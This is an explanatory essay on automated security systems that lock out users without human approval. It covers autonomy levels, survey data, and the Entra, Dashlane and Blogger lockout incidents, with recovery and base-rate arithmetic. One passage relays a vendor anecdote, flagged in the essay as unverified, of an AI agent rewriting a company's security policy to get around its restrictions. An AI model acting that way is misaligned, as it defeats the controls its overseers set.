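# Automated Security Systems That Act Without Human Approval: Mass Lockouts, Audit and Accountability

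## What security operations are and how far machines act alone

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its tools, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Large companies often run their own around the clock, and smaller ones commonly pay an outside firm to do some or all of the watching. When an alert looks like a real attack, the SOC takes a containment action, which limits the attack by restricting users or computers, for example by disabling an account, revoking a user's sessions or isolating a computer from the network.

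A false positive is a legitimate event or user that a detector classifies as malicious. If a containment action follows, the result is a lockout, in which someone who did nothing wrong loses access. Software can now go from alert to lockout in seconds without human approval, though organisations differ a great deal in whether they allow this.

### One alert from start to finish

A payroll clerk signs in from Leeds at 9.02 a.m. At 9.20, somebody signs in to the same account from São Paulo with the correct password. Both sign-ins go through the company's identity provider, the service that checks who users are before letting them into email, files, payroll and other systems. The identity provider logs the account, time, network address and device for each sign-in. There are far too many log entries for anyone to read as they arrive.

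Detection comes next. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from across the organisation and runs rules over them. One such rule compares the distance between two sign-ins with the time between them, so the SIEM raises an alert if an account signs in from Leeds and then from São Paulo eighteen minutes later. Other alerts start on the computers themselves, where endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do and can cut a machine off from the network. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey for the training body SANS Institute, asked security staff what triggers a response. Endpoint alerts were the most common answer, named by 86%, while 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

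Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is, and who should deal with it. The clerk may have switched on a VPN, a service that routes her traffic through another location, in this case Brazil. An analyst would check whether the second device is familiar and whether the new session has done anything strange, such as creating a rule that forwards her mail to an outside address. Up to this point, nothing has changed for the clerk, even if someone has made a mistake.

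The SOC then decides whether to contain the account. Waiting would give a thief more time inside it, but if the clerk is just using a VPN and it is payday, disabling her account could hold up everyone's wages. If the SOC chooses containment, the identity provider disables the account and revokes its open sessions, since an intruder who is already logged in may otherwise stay in for a while. The identity provider may also send out a risk signal, a machine-readable statement that the account may be compromised. Other services that receive the signal can then lock her out too.

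Recovery is slower. The SOC works out what happened, removes anything the intruder left behind, makes the clerk choose a new password and performs a rollback, which undoes the containment action and restores the earlier state. For a false positive, the rollback is most of the recovery, though the clerk has still lost a morning of work.

### Written rules, and agents that choose their own steps

Software can take over the middle steps in the clerk's case in two ways. The older way is the response playbook, a sequence of steps that someone wrote in advance for a given type of alert. A playbook for the clerk's case might disable any non-administrator account that signs in from two countries within an hour, revoke its sessions and open a ticket. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 76% of organisations use predefined playbooks to automate the path from detection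 to response, while 36% use machine learning for it.

The newer approach is a language-model agent, a program that is given a goal and a set of tools and uses a language model to choose each step based on the result of the last. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from fixed pipelines. A fixed pipeline takes every incident through the same steps, whereas an agent keeps a set of competing explanations and can go back for another observation when the evidence is inconclusive. Their survey covers the running of large online services, where incidents are mostly faults rather than intrusions, but the distinction also applies to security. Given the clerk's alert, an agent might check her travel bookings, then the device's history, then her mail rules, but it might take none of those steps on the next alert.

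Either kind of software can act without approval, because the need for approval doesn't depend on how the software chooses its steps. A program can disable an account on its own if its credentials allow it and its configuration doesn't make it wait for a human. A ten-line script can meet both conditions as easily as the most capable agent. Zhao and colleagues therefore grade systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, and not by model size or fluency. An agent that investigates very well but can only read logs has less authority than a script that can disable accounts.

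Playbooks and agents leave different records, though, and this matters a good deal once something has gone wrong. An audit trail consists of the records from which an independent person can establish what happened, which system did it, on what grounds and under whose authority. A playbook's rule is written before the event, so much of its audit trail already exists. If the version of the rule in force, the alert that triggered it and the times of the steps are kept, an outsider can work out why the playbook locked the account, and can usually run the rule again and get the same result. An agent has no such written rule. Its grounds for acting arise during the run, and a second run may turn out differently. Zhao and colleagues therefore want an agent to produce an investigation trajectory, which records its observations, hypotheses, tool calls, decisions and outcome checks, and keeps observed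 facts separate from inferences. Nobody can recover these from the code later if the system did not save them during the run.

Many playbooks are a middle case because they have fixed steps that are easy to understand, but start from a machine-learning model's risk score, which is neither fixed nor easy to understand.

### From manual work to full autonomy

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out five levels for security actions. Applied to the clerk's account, they look like this.

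| Level | What happens to the account |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | An analyst reads the log, decides, and disables the account by hand. |
| L1, advisory | Software recommends disabling it. The analyst weighs that with the other evidence and acts, or doesn't. |
| L2, approved autonomy (human in the loop) | Software prepares the action and waits. It disables the account once a person approves that particular action. |
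| L3, bounded autonomy (human on the loop) | Software disables the account at once, within limits that someone set in advance. A supervisor can stop it and later checks a sample. |
| L4, full autonomy | Software disables the account. People hear of it afterwards or not at all. |

Ghanem thinks most arguments about "human oversight" are over whether it means L2 or L3. At L2, the clerk keeps her access until a person has reviewed her case. At L3, a person has only reviewed a category of cases in advance and written an action envelope, the set of actions, targets and conditions within which the system may act without approval. An envelope for this company might allow the software to disable up to twenty ordinary staff accounts an hour, but never an administrator's.

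Ghanem also defines L2 more strictly than most products do. The approver must see the evidence and its uncertainty, and must reach a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. A notification that reads "Account compromised, disable?" above a single button doesn't meet these requirements, although most people would say it keeps a human in the loop.

L3 and L4 seem the same to the clerk, who is locked out within seconds either way. But an L3 system has limits on what it can do and a supervisor watching it, while an L4 system has neither. If the supervisor goes home at six and nobody takes over, the L3 system still has its limits, but nobody is watching it until morning.

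Ghanem also assigns human roles to the levels. An operator performs or approves single actions, a supervisor watches a system that runs within its envelope, and an accountable owner sets the policy and answers for outcomes at every level, including L4. That owner would normally belong to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own operations, rather than to the vendor that supplies it. The levels apply to individual actions, so a single SOC can use several at once. It might let software rank alerts at L4, disable the clerk's account at L3 and require L2 for the finance director's. Ghanem sets each action's maximum level using criteria such as how quickly someone can undo it.

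### Why the same words mean different things

Other published scales define their levels differently, so the same number can mean different degrees of autonomy. Level 4, the top of Ghanem's scale, means that no person is involved until after the system has acted. Level 4 is also the top of Zhao and colleagues' scale, but there the system executes pre-approved, reversible actions within set limits and has a kill switch, which is roughly Ghanem's Level 3. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation into a scale from 0 to 5 for tools that probe systems for weaknesses, and a Level 4 tool on that scale still needs human oversight.

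Beneath the disagreement over numbering is a deeper one about what "autonomy" means. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, reserves the word for systems that adapt to situations their designers never programmed, and calls everything else automation. By that definition, a script that disables accounts all night with nobody watching is merely automated, while Ghanem's table puts it at L4. Both usages are defensible, but Ghanem's is the useful one for the clerk because it depends on whether anyone could have stopped the lockout. "Full autonomy" in this sense does not imply intelligence.

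Vendors use the word "autonomous" even more loosely. Mayoral-Vilches cites XBOW, whose software searches for security flaws. XBOW advertised a "fully autonomous" tester that "requires no human input", but its security team reviewed the findings before submitting them to the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. (Mayoral-Vilches works on a comparable tool, so he is not a neutral critic, but XBOW itself disclosed the review.) Dropzone AI, which sells investigation agents to SOCs, calls the "autonomous SOC" an industry concept and applies it to everything from basic playbooks to operations with no human review at any stage. Its own five-step scale puts playbooks on the second step, below AI that gathers evidence for an analyst to judge. The scale ranks tools by sophistication. Ranking them by authority would often reverse the order, because a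 playbook may disable accounts without approval, while AI that only gathers evidence doesn't disable any.

A buyer learns very little from the word "autonomous" on a data sheet. It is more useful to know which actions the product can take in production without prior human approval.

### How much authority teams grant

Surveys mostly measure whether security teams use AI, not what they let it do. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) puts adoption at 77% of organisations, chiefly for phishing detection (52%), intrusion and anomaly response (46%) and user behaviour analysis (40%). Of the organisations surveyed, 41% named the need for human oversight as a hurdle. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, with 36% having made it a defined part of their SOC's operations and 43% using it informally. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot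 counts towards the 79%, so the figure doesn't show whether AI is allowed to disable an account.

The closest figure on how many organizations let software triage alerts alone comes from a vendor report, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. In it, 57% of respondents require a person to review every AI verdict before an alert closes, so at most 43% let the software close some alerts without review. A wrongly closed alert lets an intruder carry on, but it doesn't lock anyone out.

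Lockouts come from containment, where the automation figures are lower. When Lemon asked whether organisations had integrated automated response, 13% said fully, 66% partly and 15% not at all. The full share was 16% a year earlier, and Lemon suggests that worry about false positives and business impact explains the drop. That may be right, but the sample was only about 300, so the drop amounts to about nine respondents. "Fully" might also include playbooks that run from end to end only after an analyst approves them. In the same survey, only 3% said they typically respond to a confirmed threat within seconds, against 40% within minutes and 38% within hours. If 13% let software contain attacks without approval, one would expect more of them to respond within seconds.

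Darktrace came closest to asking directly whether security teams allow AI to act without approval. In its 2026 survey, 14% of security professionals said they let AI act independently, including some remediation actions, 70% let it act only with human approval, and 13% limit it to recommendations. Darktrace sells defensive AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and "some remediation actions" could mean as little as quarantining one email.

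A third estimate is lower. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) drew 536 responses, all from organisations that use AI or plan to. Among those that use it for security, 7% describe their deployment as fully autonomous, which the questionnaire defined as operating "with very little oversight", so even these deployments have some oversight. Bromiley, who works for Prophet Security, also asked where people trust AI decisions without human involvement. Incident response and alert triage were each chosen by 37%, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. Response depends on that confirmation, so it is a bit odd that some respondents seem to trust AI more to respond to a threat than to confirm it.

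Published research systems are no more autonomous. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems for service operations. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two had controlled evidence of better outcomes in production.

Roughly one team in ten gives AI substantial freedom to contain threats, and most of the others want a person to approve first. The share of organisations with at least one fixed rule that disables accounts or isolates devices without approval is probably much higher. Darktrace and Bromiley asked about AI, and respondents may not have thought of conventional playbooks when answering. Lemon's 66% with partial automation could also include many rules that act without approval. None of these surveys separates playbooks that wait for approval from those that don't.

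### Audit, investigation and civil claim

Suppose the software was wrong about the clerk, and a customer's payment failed because the clerk could not release it. Accountability is the duty of a named person or organisation to explain an outcome like this and bear its consequences. They may owe the explanation to different kinds of people.

In an audit, someone independent of the team that ran the system checks whether the controls were in place and worked. The auditor judges this against existing criteria, such as the company's own policy or a published security standard. An audit can happen even if nobody was harmed. The auditor reports the findings, and management has to fix them or justify leaving them.

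A public regulator, such as a data protection or financial authority, investigates whether the firm broke a rule that the regulator enforces. Depending on its statute, it may have the power to demand documents, order changes and impose a fine, which usually goes to the state rather than the customer.

In a civil claim, a customer that has suffered a loss sues the party it holds responsible. The customer must generally prove that this party owed it a duty, under a contract or the general law, and that a breach of that duty caused the loss. The court can award compensation, but it considers whether the company's controls are sound overall only as far as the case depends on them.

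A company can pass one of these and fail another. If the software stayed within its limits all morning, an auditor may have nothing to report, but the customer may still have a good claim that whoever set those limits was careless.

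## How an automated defence locks out many users at once

The automated defence that made the payroll clerk lose a morning can do the same to thousands of people at once, but only if four things go wrong in turn. First, a risk signal marks legitimate accounts as compromised, because of a fault or because an attacker provoked it. A standing policy, written long before, then blocks those accounts. Nothing limits how many accounts the policy can block. Finally, recovery falls to staff and tools that normally handle one user at a time.

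Each of these four does fairly little harm without the other three. A false signal that triggers no policy is a nuisance for analysts, and if a policy stops after locking twenty accounts, a help desk can restore them in a morning. In April 2025, some Microsoft Entra ID customers had all four on the same weekend, and they published enough detail for outsiders to trace the failure.

### A precaution at Microsoft sets off false alarms

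Microsoft Entra ID is a cloud identity provider. Each customer organisation has its own directory of users and settings, called a tenant. When a user signs in, Entra gives a program such as Teams a refresh token, which lets the program renew its access without asking for the password again. A thief who copies the token may be able to get in as that user.

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been writing some of these tokens into its internal logs, when it should have recorded only metadata about them. It said this affected a small percentage of users. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens, a sensible precaution that should have required each user only to sign in once more. But the procedure also generated alerts that the users' credentials had leaked. These alerts appeared in Entra ID Protection, the part of Entra that estimates how likely an account is to have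 been compromised. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025) carried Microsoft's explanation, in which the company also said it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

Administrators knew none of this when the alerts arrived. BleepingComputer's first report, which the French site Wancore reposted, drew on a Reddit thread where they discussed the alerts. At one managed service provider, a firm that runs IT for other companies, about a third of accounts had lost access within the past hour or so. A company that monitors security for many clients had received more than 20,000 leaked-credential notifications overnight. The accounts had multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They showed no suspicious sign-ins and did not appear in the breach-checking service Have I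 Been Pwned. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) pointed out that Entra had even flagged users who sign in without a password, though a leaked password is an unlikely problem for them.

The administrators suspected an application called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their tenants minutes before the alerts. One of them reported that a Microsoft engineer had blamed its rollout. Microsoft told another customer that the cause was a regional outage, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), although nobody had reported or logged one.

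Microsoft's later explanation concerned the logged tokens and did not mention MACE, but the two accounts are probably compatible. The best evidence is in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation...* (2025), a blog post whose author was locked out and checked his own tenant's audit log. An internal Microsoft process created the MACE application at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April. At 05:01, the application changed the date from which his refresh tokens counted as valid, which cancelled all older tokens. MACE was therefore very likely the tool that Microsoft used to invalidate the tokens. If so, the administrators identified the right application but were wrong about why it had appeared.

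Microsoft's date for the alerts conflicts with other records. Microsoft stated that it sent them between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the blogger's log entries are from Saturday. Vumetric's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025), an entry in a security news feed, lists BleepingComputer's first report at 22:04 on 19 April. The entry gives no time zone, but by then BleepingComputer was already describing alerts that had begun the night before. Moving Microsoft's window back one day would put the blogger's 05:01 entry inside it and fit the press reports. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft gave the wrong date. Such an error would matter because the window was the obvious guide to which alerts an administrator could safely cancel.

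### Who blocked the users

Microsoft admitted to generating alerts by mistake, but in Entra, alerting and blocking are separate steps. At each sign-in, ID Protection passes the user's risk level to Conditional Access, which applies the customer's own access rules. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* lists three controls the customer can apply to a risky user: a recovery procedure that Microsoft manages, a forced password change, or a block that lasts until someone deals with the risk. Without such a rule, a false alert should not block anyone, though the user would still have to sign in again because their token was cancelled.

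The error codes are the best evidence of who blocked the sign-ins. An administrator on Reddit reported code 53003, which a Microsoft employee explained in the forum thread *Authentication problem from cli* means that a Conditional Access policy configured on the tenant blocked the sign-in. Entra also has built-in blocks, controlled by Microsoft, for sign-ins that are almost certainly malicious, but these have a different code, 50053. So Microsoft produced the false signal, and at least some customers' own policies carried out the blocks. This was probably the usual pattern, since Entra is designed to work this way, but the evidence for the code is an anonymous Reddit comment that the press repeated.

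The blogger's own case is less clear. Entra's sign-in log attributed his block to "risk detected by the home tenant", yet he found that Conditional Access had blocked no sign-ins in his tenant. He may have been signing in to another organisation's Teams workspace as a guest, though he doesn't say. According to Microsoft, Entra calculates a guest's risk in the guest's home tenant, but the host's policy can act on it. If that happened here, the block was in the host's tenant, and one false flag can shut a user out of every organisation they visit as a guest. Only the user or the user's own organisation can clear the flag, not the host's administrators.

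Microsoft now says its leaked-credential check compares a stolen password with the user's current one and raises an alert only if they match. It calls the result verified exposure, "not a heuristic or probabilistic signal". An administrator who believed that had good grounds for letting the signal trigger an immediate block, so it would be harsh to call the customers careless. The April alerts carried the same label, but they came from the token procedure and evidently hadn't passed any such comparison. Conditional Access works from the risk level, so it couldn't distinguish these alerts from verified ones. A signal with a very good record carries its own danger because people are most willing to act on it without checking.

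Customers did choose what happened to flagged users. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* warns that blocking can stop legitimate users from working, and recommends letting them clear the risk themselves by passing MFA and changing their password. A wrongly flagged user could then be back at work within minutes, whereas a user under a plain block needs an administrator. Users who haven't registered for MFA in advance can't use self-service, and an ordinary password change outside the recovery procedure doesn't clear the risk. Low user risk lapses after six months, but medium and high risk remain until the user completes the recovery procedure or an administrator steps in.

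People wrote all of these policies. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, CrowdStrike's chief executive George Kurtz told a story about an AI agent that rewrote a "Fortune 50" company's security policy to get around its restrictions. The story is an unverified vendor anecdote, and SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) retells it without naming the company.

### Why the number of targets matters

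In Microsoft's guide to risk policies, administrators choose the users, resources, risk level and control. The recommended policy covers all users and all resources, and none of the steps limits how many people it may block in an hour. Microsoft advises administrators to start in report-only mode, which shows what a policy would have done without enforcing it. This is a good test of how the policy behaves on ordinary days, but a trial in March 2025 would not have shown administrators what would happen on 19 April.

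A cap on lockouts matters most when a detector's errors have a common cause. Imagine a company with 20,000 users and a detector that wrongly flags one account in 10,000 each day, an average of two a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of twenty or more on the same day is less than one in ten trillion, so a cap would seem unnecessary. But if the detector receives bad data about every account, it can flag all 20,000 within minutes, however accurate it has been until then.

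Many different faults could each lock out many users at once. A server's clock may drift until ordinary sign-ins look suspicious, or a fraud filter may be far too broad, as in Bank of America's account freezes. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a single bad update also affected a great many machines, but it crashed them without any containment action.

A sudden burst of containment actions, unlike a single one, therefore means that either somebody is attacking the whole organisation or the signal is broken. In both cases a person should look at it quickly. The envelope in the clerk's company, which let the software disable up to twenty ordinary accounts an hour, would have limited a five-hour run of false alerts to about a hundred lockouts. But if thieves really had stolen 20,000 passwords, it would have left nearly all the accounts open.

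### Lockouts that an attacker sets off

An automated defence can lock out the wrong person even when the signal it acts on is accurate. Dashlane's password manager keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted vault. To add a new phone or computer, the user enters a six-digit code from an email or an authentication app. Dashlane then registers the device and sends it a copy of the vault, which only the user's master password can open.

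On Sunday 31 May 2026, an attacker began making huge numbers of automated guesses at these codes. Dashlane (2026) reported that its security systems "operated as intended" and automatically locked the targeted accounts. The attacker still guessed correct codes for fewer than twenty users on personal plans and downloaded their encrypted vaults. Dashlane found no evidence that anyone had got into its internal systems. It later restored access to the suspended accounts and closed its investigation on 4 June.

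The system correctly detected an attack on these accounts, but it locked out the owners, who had done nothing wrong, while the attacker moved on to the next account. Anyone who can submit wrong codes for an account can get its owner suspended. According to Dashlane, this attacker wanted to register devices, so the lockouts were a side effect, but someone who only wanted to cause disruption could use the same method to lock users out deliberately.

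Guessing attacks lock out many users because an attacker who gets only a few guesses per account must try a great many accounts. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the system suspends an account after five wrong guesses, the attacker has a five-in-a-million chance per account and must try about 200,000 accounts to expect one success. Almost all of those accounts end up suspended. Ten successes would mean about two million suspensions. Either the Dashlane attack was enormous or the attacker got far more than five guesses at some accounts. Dashlane hasn't published how many guesses it allowed or how many accounts it suspended.

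A cap on lockouts would have been a poor remedy here, because every account left open would have given the attacker more guesses. The attack was on the registration of new devices, so Dashlane could perhaps have done better by pausing registration for the targeted accounts and leaving the owners' existing devices alone. Its later changes similarly affect mainly the attacker. It added network filters against malicious traffic and began adding further checks to the registration process.

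Whether an outsider can trigger a lockout also depends on which signal the defence uses. According to Microsoft, Entra ID Protection raises a sign-in risk detection only when the correct credentials were used. A stranger therefore can't raise a user's risk level that way by entering wrong passwords, whereas Dashlane's defence was triggered by failed attempts, which anyone can make.

Dashlane users received an email saying that someone had tried to register a device and that they should contact support. Help Net Security's *Brute-force attack triggers Dashlane account lockouts* reported that some couldn't tell whether the email was genuine, since it arrived before Dashlane had explained the incident publicly. They were right to be wary, because phishing emails often claim that an account has been suspended. Dashlane marked the incident as resolved on 31 May and moved it back to "monitoring"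 the next day. *Dashlane users locked out after brute-force attacks target password manager accounts* (Thubron, 2026) noted complaints about slow support from people who had lost access to the tool that held all their other passwords.

### Restored, then locked again

On the evening of 4 August 2026, Google began falsely flagging blogs on its Blogger service for malware. To protect visitors, Google locks blogs that it believes distribute malware. This time it locked blogs that had run for years without trouble, including one that was eighteen years old, and their owners lost access to the dashboards they used to manage them. The next day, Google told PPC Land that a bug had incorrectly flagged "some" sites for less than a day (*Blogger owners face 89-day deletion clock as Google malware flags misfire*, 2026).

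Nobody outside Google knows how many Blogger users it mistakenly locked out. SC Media's *Google mistakenly locks hundreds of Blogger websites* put the number of locked websites in the hundreds. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* gives thousands in its headline but hundreds in its text, and counted more than 500 people who had clicked "I have the same question" on the main forum thread.

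The email to owners cited the malware policy, while the dashboard cited Blogger's general guidelines, and neither identified the offending page or file. Some owners checked Search Console and Safe Browsing, two other Google services that report malware, and found no warnings. Google might have avoided some of these lockouts if it had required a matching result from another of its services before locking a site, although a second check only helps if the same bug doesn't affect it.

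Dashboards for the locked accounts also showed 89 days until permanent deletion, with a button for requesting a review. Much of the case for letting software act alone is that a lockout is normally reversible, but here the damage would have become permanent if the owner did nothing and Google didn't notice its mistake. Owners who tried to save their work with Google's export tool had mixed results, and one with more than 2,000 articles got an export that seemed incomplete.

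The appeals seem to have made little difference. Several owners got their blogs back without appealing, while another had asked for reviews and seen no change. PPC Land inferred that Google had corrected the error centrally. This is the sensible way to undo errors with a common cause, because reviewing hundreds of appeals one by one would mean finding the same error each time.

But some restored blogs went down again, according to SC Media and it-daily's *False Alarm*. Users suspected that the flags followed changes to a blog's homepage or template, it-daily reported. If they were right, an owner who removed suspicious-looking code after regaining access might have triggered the next lock. Google was still working on a fix on the evening of 5 August, after the first restorations. Operators have to stop the faulty signal before they reverse its effects, or the system may repeat the action.

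### The recovery queue

Suppose N users lose access at the same moment and staff restore r of them per hour. The first user waits 1/r hours, the second 2/r, and the last N/r. The average wait is about N/(2r) hours, so the N users together lose about N²/(2r) user-hours of access.

With r = 200, the results are as follows.

| Users locked out together | Wait for the last user | Total user-hours lost |
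|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 15 minutes | about 6 |
| 500 | 2.5 hours | 625 |
| 2,000 | 10 hours | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 100 hours | 1,000,000 |

The largest lockout in the table has 400 times as many users as the smallest and causes 160,000 times as many lost hours. The hours lost grow with the square of the number of users because each additional user waits behind everyone already in the queue.

A rate of 200 an hour is generous, because if it takes six minutes to check one user's identity and restore the account, it requires twenty people working without a break. The calculation also assumes that they work day and night, and it counts all the time users spend waiting, including when they would have been asleep. The Entra lockouts fell on the Easter weekend, so users probably lost fewer working hours than they would have if the same number of lockouts had happened on a normal working day.

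The total falls only slightly if the lockouts are spread over several hours. If 20,000 users are locked out evenly over five hours, 4,000 join the queue each hour while 200 leave it, and the total is still about 950,000 user-hours.

Doubling the support staff halves the user-hours lost, but halving the number of lockouts cuts them to a quarter, because the loss grows with the square of the number of users who need staff help. Self-service reduces the loss by lowering that number. If 80% of the 20,000 users can clear the risk themselves, each spends a few minutes doing so, and the remaining 4,000 lose about 40,000 user-hours, or 4% of the original million. This is a strong argument for registering everyone for MFA before an incident. Mass self-service can still be difficult, since Microsoft (2024) warns that mass password resets often put an overwhelming strain on IT staff.

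Bulk rollback removes the queue. If an administrator can restore all 20,000 accounts with one command after two hours, the loss is 20,000 × 2 = 40,000 user-hours, and it grows in proportion to N rather than N². Under Entra's ordinary recovery steps, an administrator mostly opens one user's record at a time, but Microsoft also offers a script that dismisses the risk for every flagged user in a tenant.

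The script does not separate false alerts from real ones, and some of the flagged users' passwords may really have been stolen. Petri advised administrators to check when Entra last updated each user's risk and to clear only the accounts that the incident had affected. Microsoft's apparent dating error could make this check unreliable. An administrator who cleared only the alerts from 04:00 to 09:00 UTC on 20 April would have missed the blogger's account, which MACE had acted on at 05:01 the day before, and might have cleared a genuine alert raised in those hours. A safe bulk rollback requires each action to be labelled with its cause, so that staff can undo only the actions caused by the fault.

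Diagnosis takes time as well. A broken signal and a real mass theft of passwords look much the same at first, and it would be reckless to restore everyone before ruling out the theft. Microsoft's service health dashboard showed nothing about the problem in the blogger's tenant. The administrator who reported the Microsoft engineer's explanation said the engineer needed an hour to reclassify the ticket from a compromise to a lockout. With 20,000 people waiting, an hour's delay means 20,000 lost user-hours, which is small next to the million lost in the queue but half the total lost in the two-hour bulk rollback.

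The formula also gives every user equal weight. If each account takes equally long to restore, restoring the payroll clerk's account first on payday doesn't change the total number of hours, but it can prevent much of the harm.

### When administrators lose access too

The rate r depends on people who can sign in. Entra requires one security role to dismiss a user's risk and another to change the policy that causes the blocks. In many organisations, only a few people have either role. If a policy that covers all users blocks those people too, r falls to zero and the queue doesn't move. The managed service provider that lost a third of its accounts in April 2025 had a similar problem, because its clients would have called its staff for help.

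A user of Microsoft's public help forum described an extreme case in Microsoft Q&A's *error code 53003* (2026). He had switched on a policy that blocked his own access. His was the only administrator account, so no one else could sign in to delete the policy. When he contacted Microsoft's business support, it also asked him to sign in first.

The usual protection is an emergency access (or "break-glass") account, which has full administrative rights and isn't used in normal work. Microsoft recommends having at least two, and its guide to risk policies advises administrators to exclude these accounts so that the automated defence can't lock them out along with everyone else's. Practical 365's *Lifeline or Liability* describes what happens otherwise as a circular dependency, in which the policy locks administrators out in the emergency the accounts exist for. The accounts must now also use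 MFA, so anyone signing in to one needs the second factor as well as the password. Keeping the only copy of either in a password manager is risky, because the manager can lock its owner out too, as Dashlane's users found.

Excluding these accounts is risky because a thief who steals one has full control of the tenant, and the policy that would have blocked a clerk's stolen account won't block this one. An organisation can reduce the danger with a second factor that resists phishing and an alarm on every sign-in, though the alarm only helps if someone is on duty to notice it.

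## When acting without approval is worth the errors

If Entra's customers had required a person to approve each block in April 2025, the false alerts would probably have locked out far fewer people, because anyone reviewing thousands of requests would eventually have noticed that they made no sense. But the same requirement would have left a real thief free to act until someone opened the alert. Whether automatic blocking is worth its errors depends on how often the alerts are right, how much harm a wrongful block does, and how much damage a thief can do before a person responds.

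### The case for speed

An intruder who steals one account usually wants something that the account can't reach, so they move on to other computers. Security firms call the time between getting in and that first move the breakout time. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes and the fastest at 51 seconds. In the 2026 edition, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences and only counts intrusions that its own staff tracked, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, the 38% of organisations that told Lemon they take hours to respond to a confirmed threat would usually be too late.

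A reviewer who answers within five minutes would be in time to stop the average intruder, but not the fastest. Providing that reviewer around the clock is expensive, because a week has 168 hours and covering them takes more than four full-time staff, before holidays and illness. Analysts also receive more alerts than they can check promptly. If one detector raises 55 alerts a day and each takes twenty minutes to check, they take about 18 hours, or more than two analysts' working days. A large SOC runs many detectors, so real alerts wait in a queue behind false ones.

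Delay also makes containment more disruptive. At 9.20, the payroll clerk's SOC could have stopped the intruder by disabling one account. An hour later, the intruder may control an administrator's account and be running a program on the file server, and stopping them could mean taking the server offline for everybody. A system that sometimes locks out a clerk by mistake may therefore prevent a much larger interruption later.

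These arguments support any system that acts before a person approves, including one with preset limits and a supervisor (human on the loop). Full autonomy needs a further argument for dropping the limits and the supervisor, which is that any cap low enough to prevent a mass lockout, like the twenty an hour at the clerk's company, also lets a mass attack through. Requiring a supervisor to lift the cap by hand brings back the delay.

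### What the AI Cyber Challenge tested

The best public evidence that software can do skilled security work alone comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, reported that the rules banned human interaction. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, the final lasted about 143 hours and covered 53 projects. Seven systems ran without human intervention and managed their own servers, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit.

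The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, at a cost of about $152 per task, and also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, and Ghanem repeats this. All seven systems together found the 54, so a company that installed one of them shouldn't expect the same result.

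Six days of unsupervised work at this level is impressive, but flaw-finding is easier to verify than containment. A system that suspects a flaw can prove it by producing an input that makes the program fail, and it can test a patch before anyone relies on it. The scoring rewarded such proof. Software can gather more evidence about the clerk's sign-in from São Paulo, but it has no comparable test, and the only way to be sure may be to phone the clerk. The consequences of an error also differ, since a bad patch cost a team points, while a bad containment action stops someone from working.

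The organisers also knew where they had planted the flaws, so they could count the ones that every system missed. A SOC often learns about the intrusions it missed months later or never, so it's hard to know how good its detector is.

### Why most alarms are false

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, titled one of its forecasts *Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*. The forecast concerns the security operations centre (SOC) as a whole. It could come true even if every SOC let software disable accounts overnight, because people could still be running investigations decades from now. The sceptics have a better argument, which applies to each individual action and requires only arithmetic.

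Suppose a company has 50,000 accounts, 5 of which thieves control. Its detector flags 99% of compromised accounts (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags about 5 compromised accounts and about 50 of the 49,995 legitimate ones. Only about 9% of the 55 flags are correct, even though the detector judges 99.9% of legitimate accounts correctly.

People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy: they judge a positive result by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to computer security. Its example is a small network with a couple of dozen users that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million come from an attack. Even a detector that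 caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. In Axelsson's example, with the false-alarm rate fixed at one in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more, as the example of the company with 50,000 accounts shows (all figures illustrative).

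| False-positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
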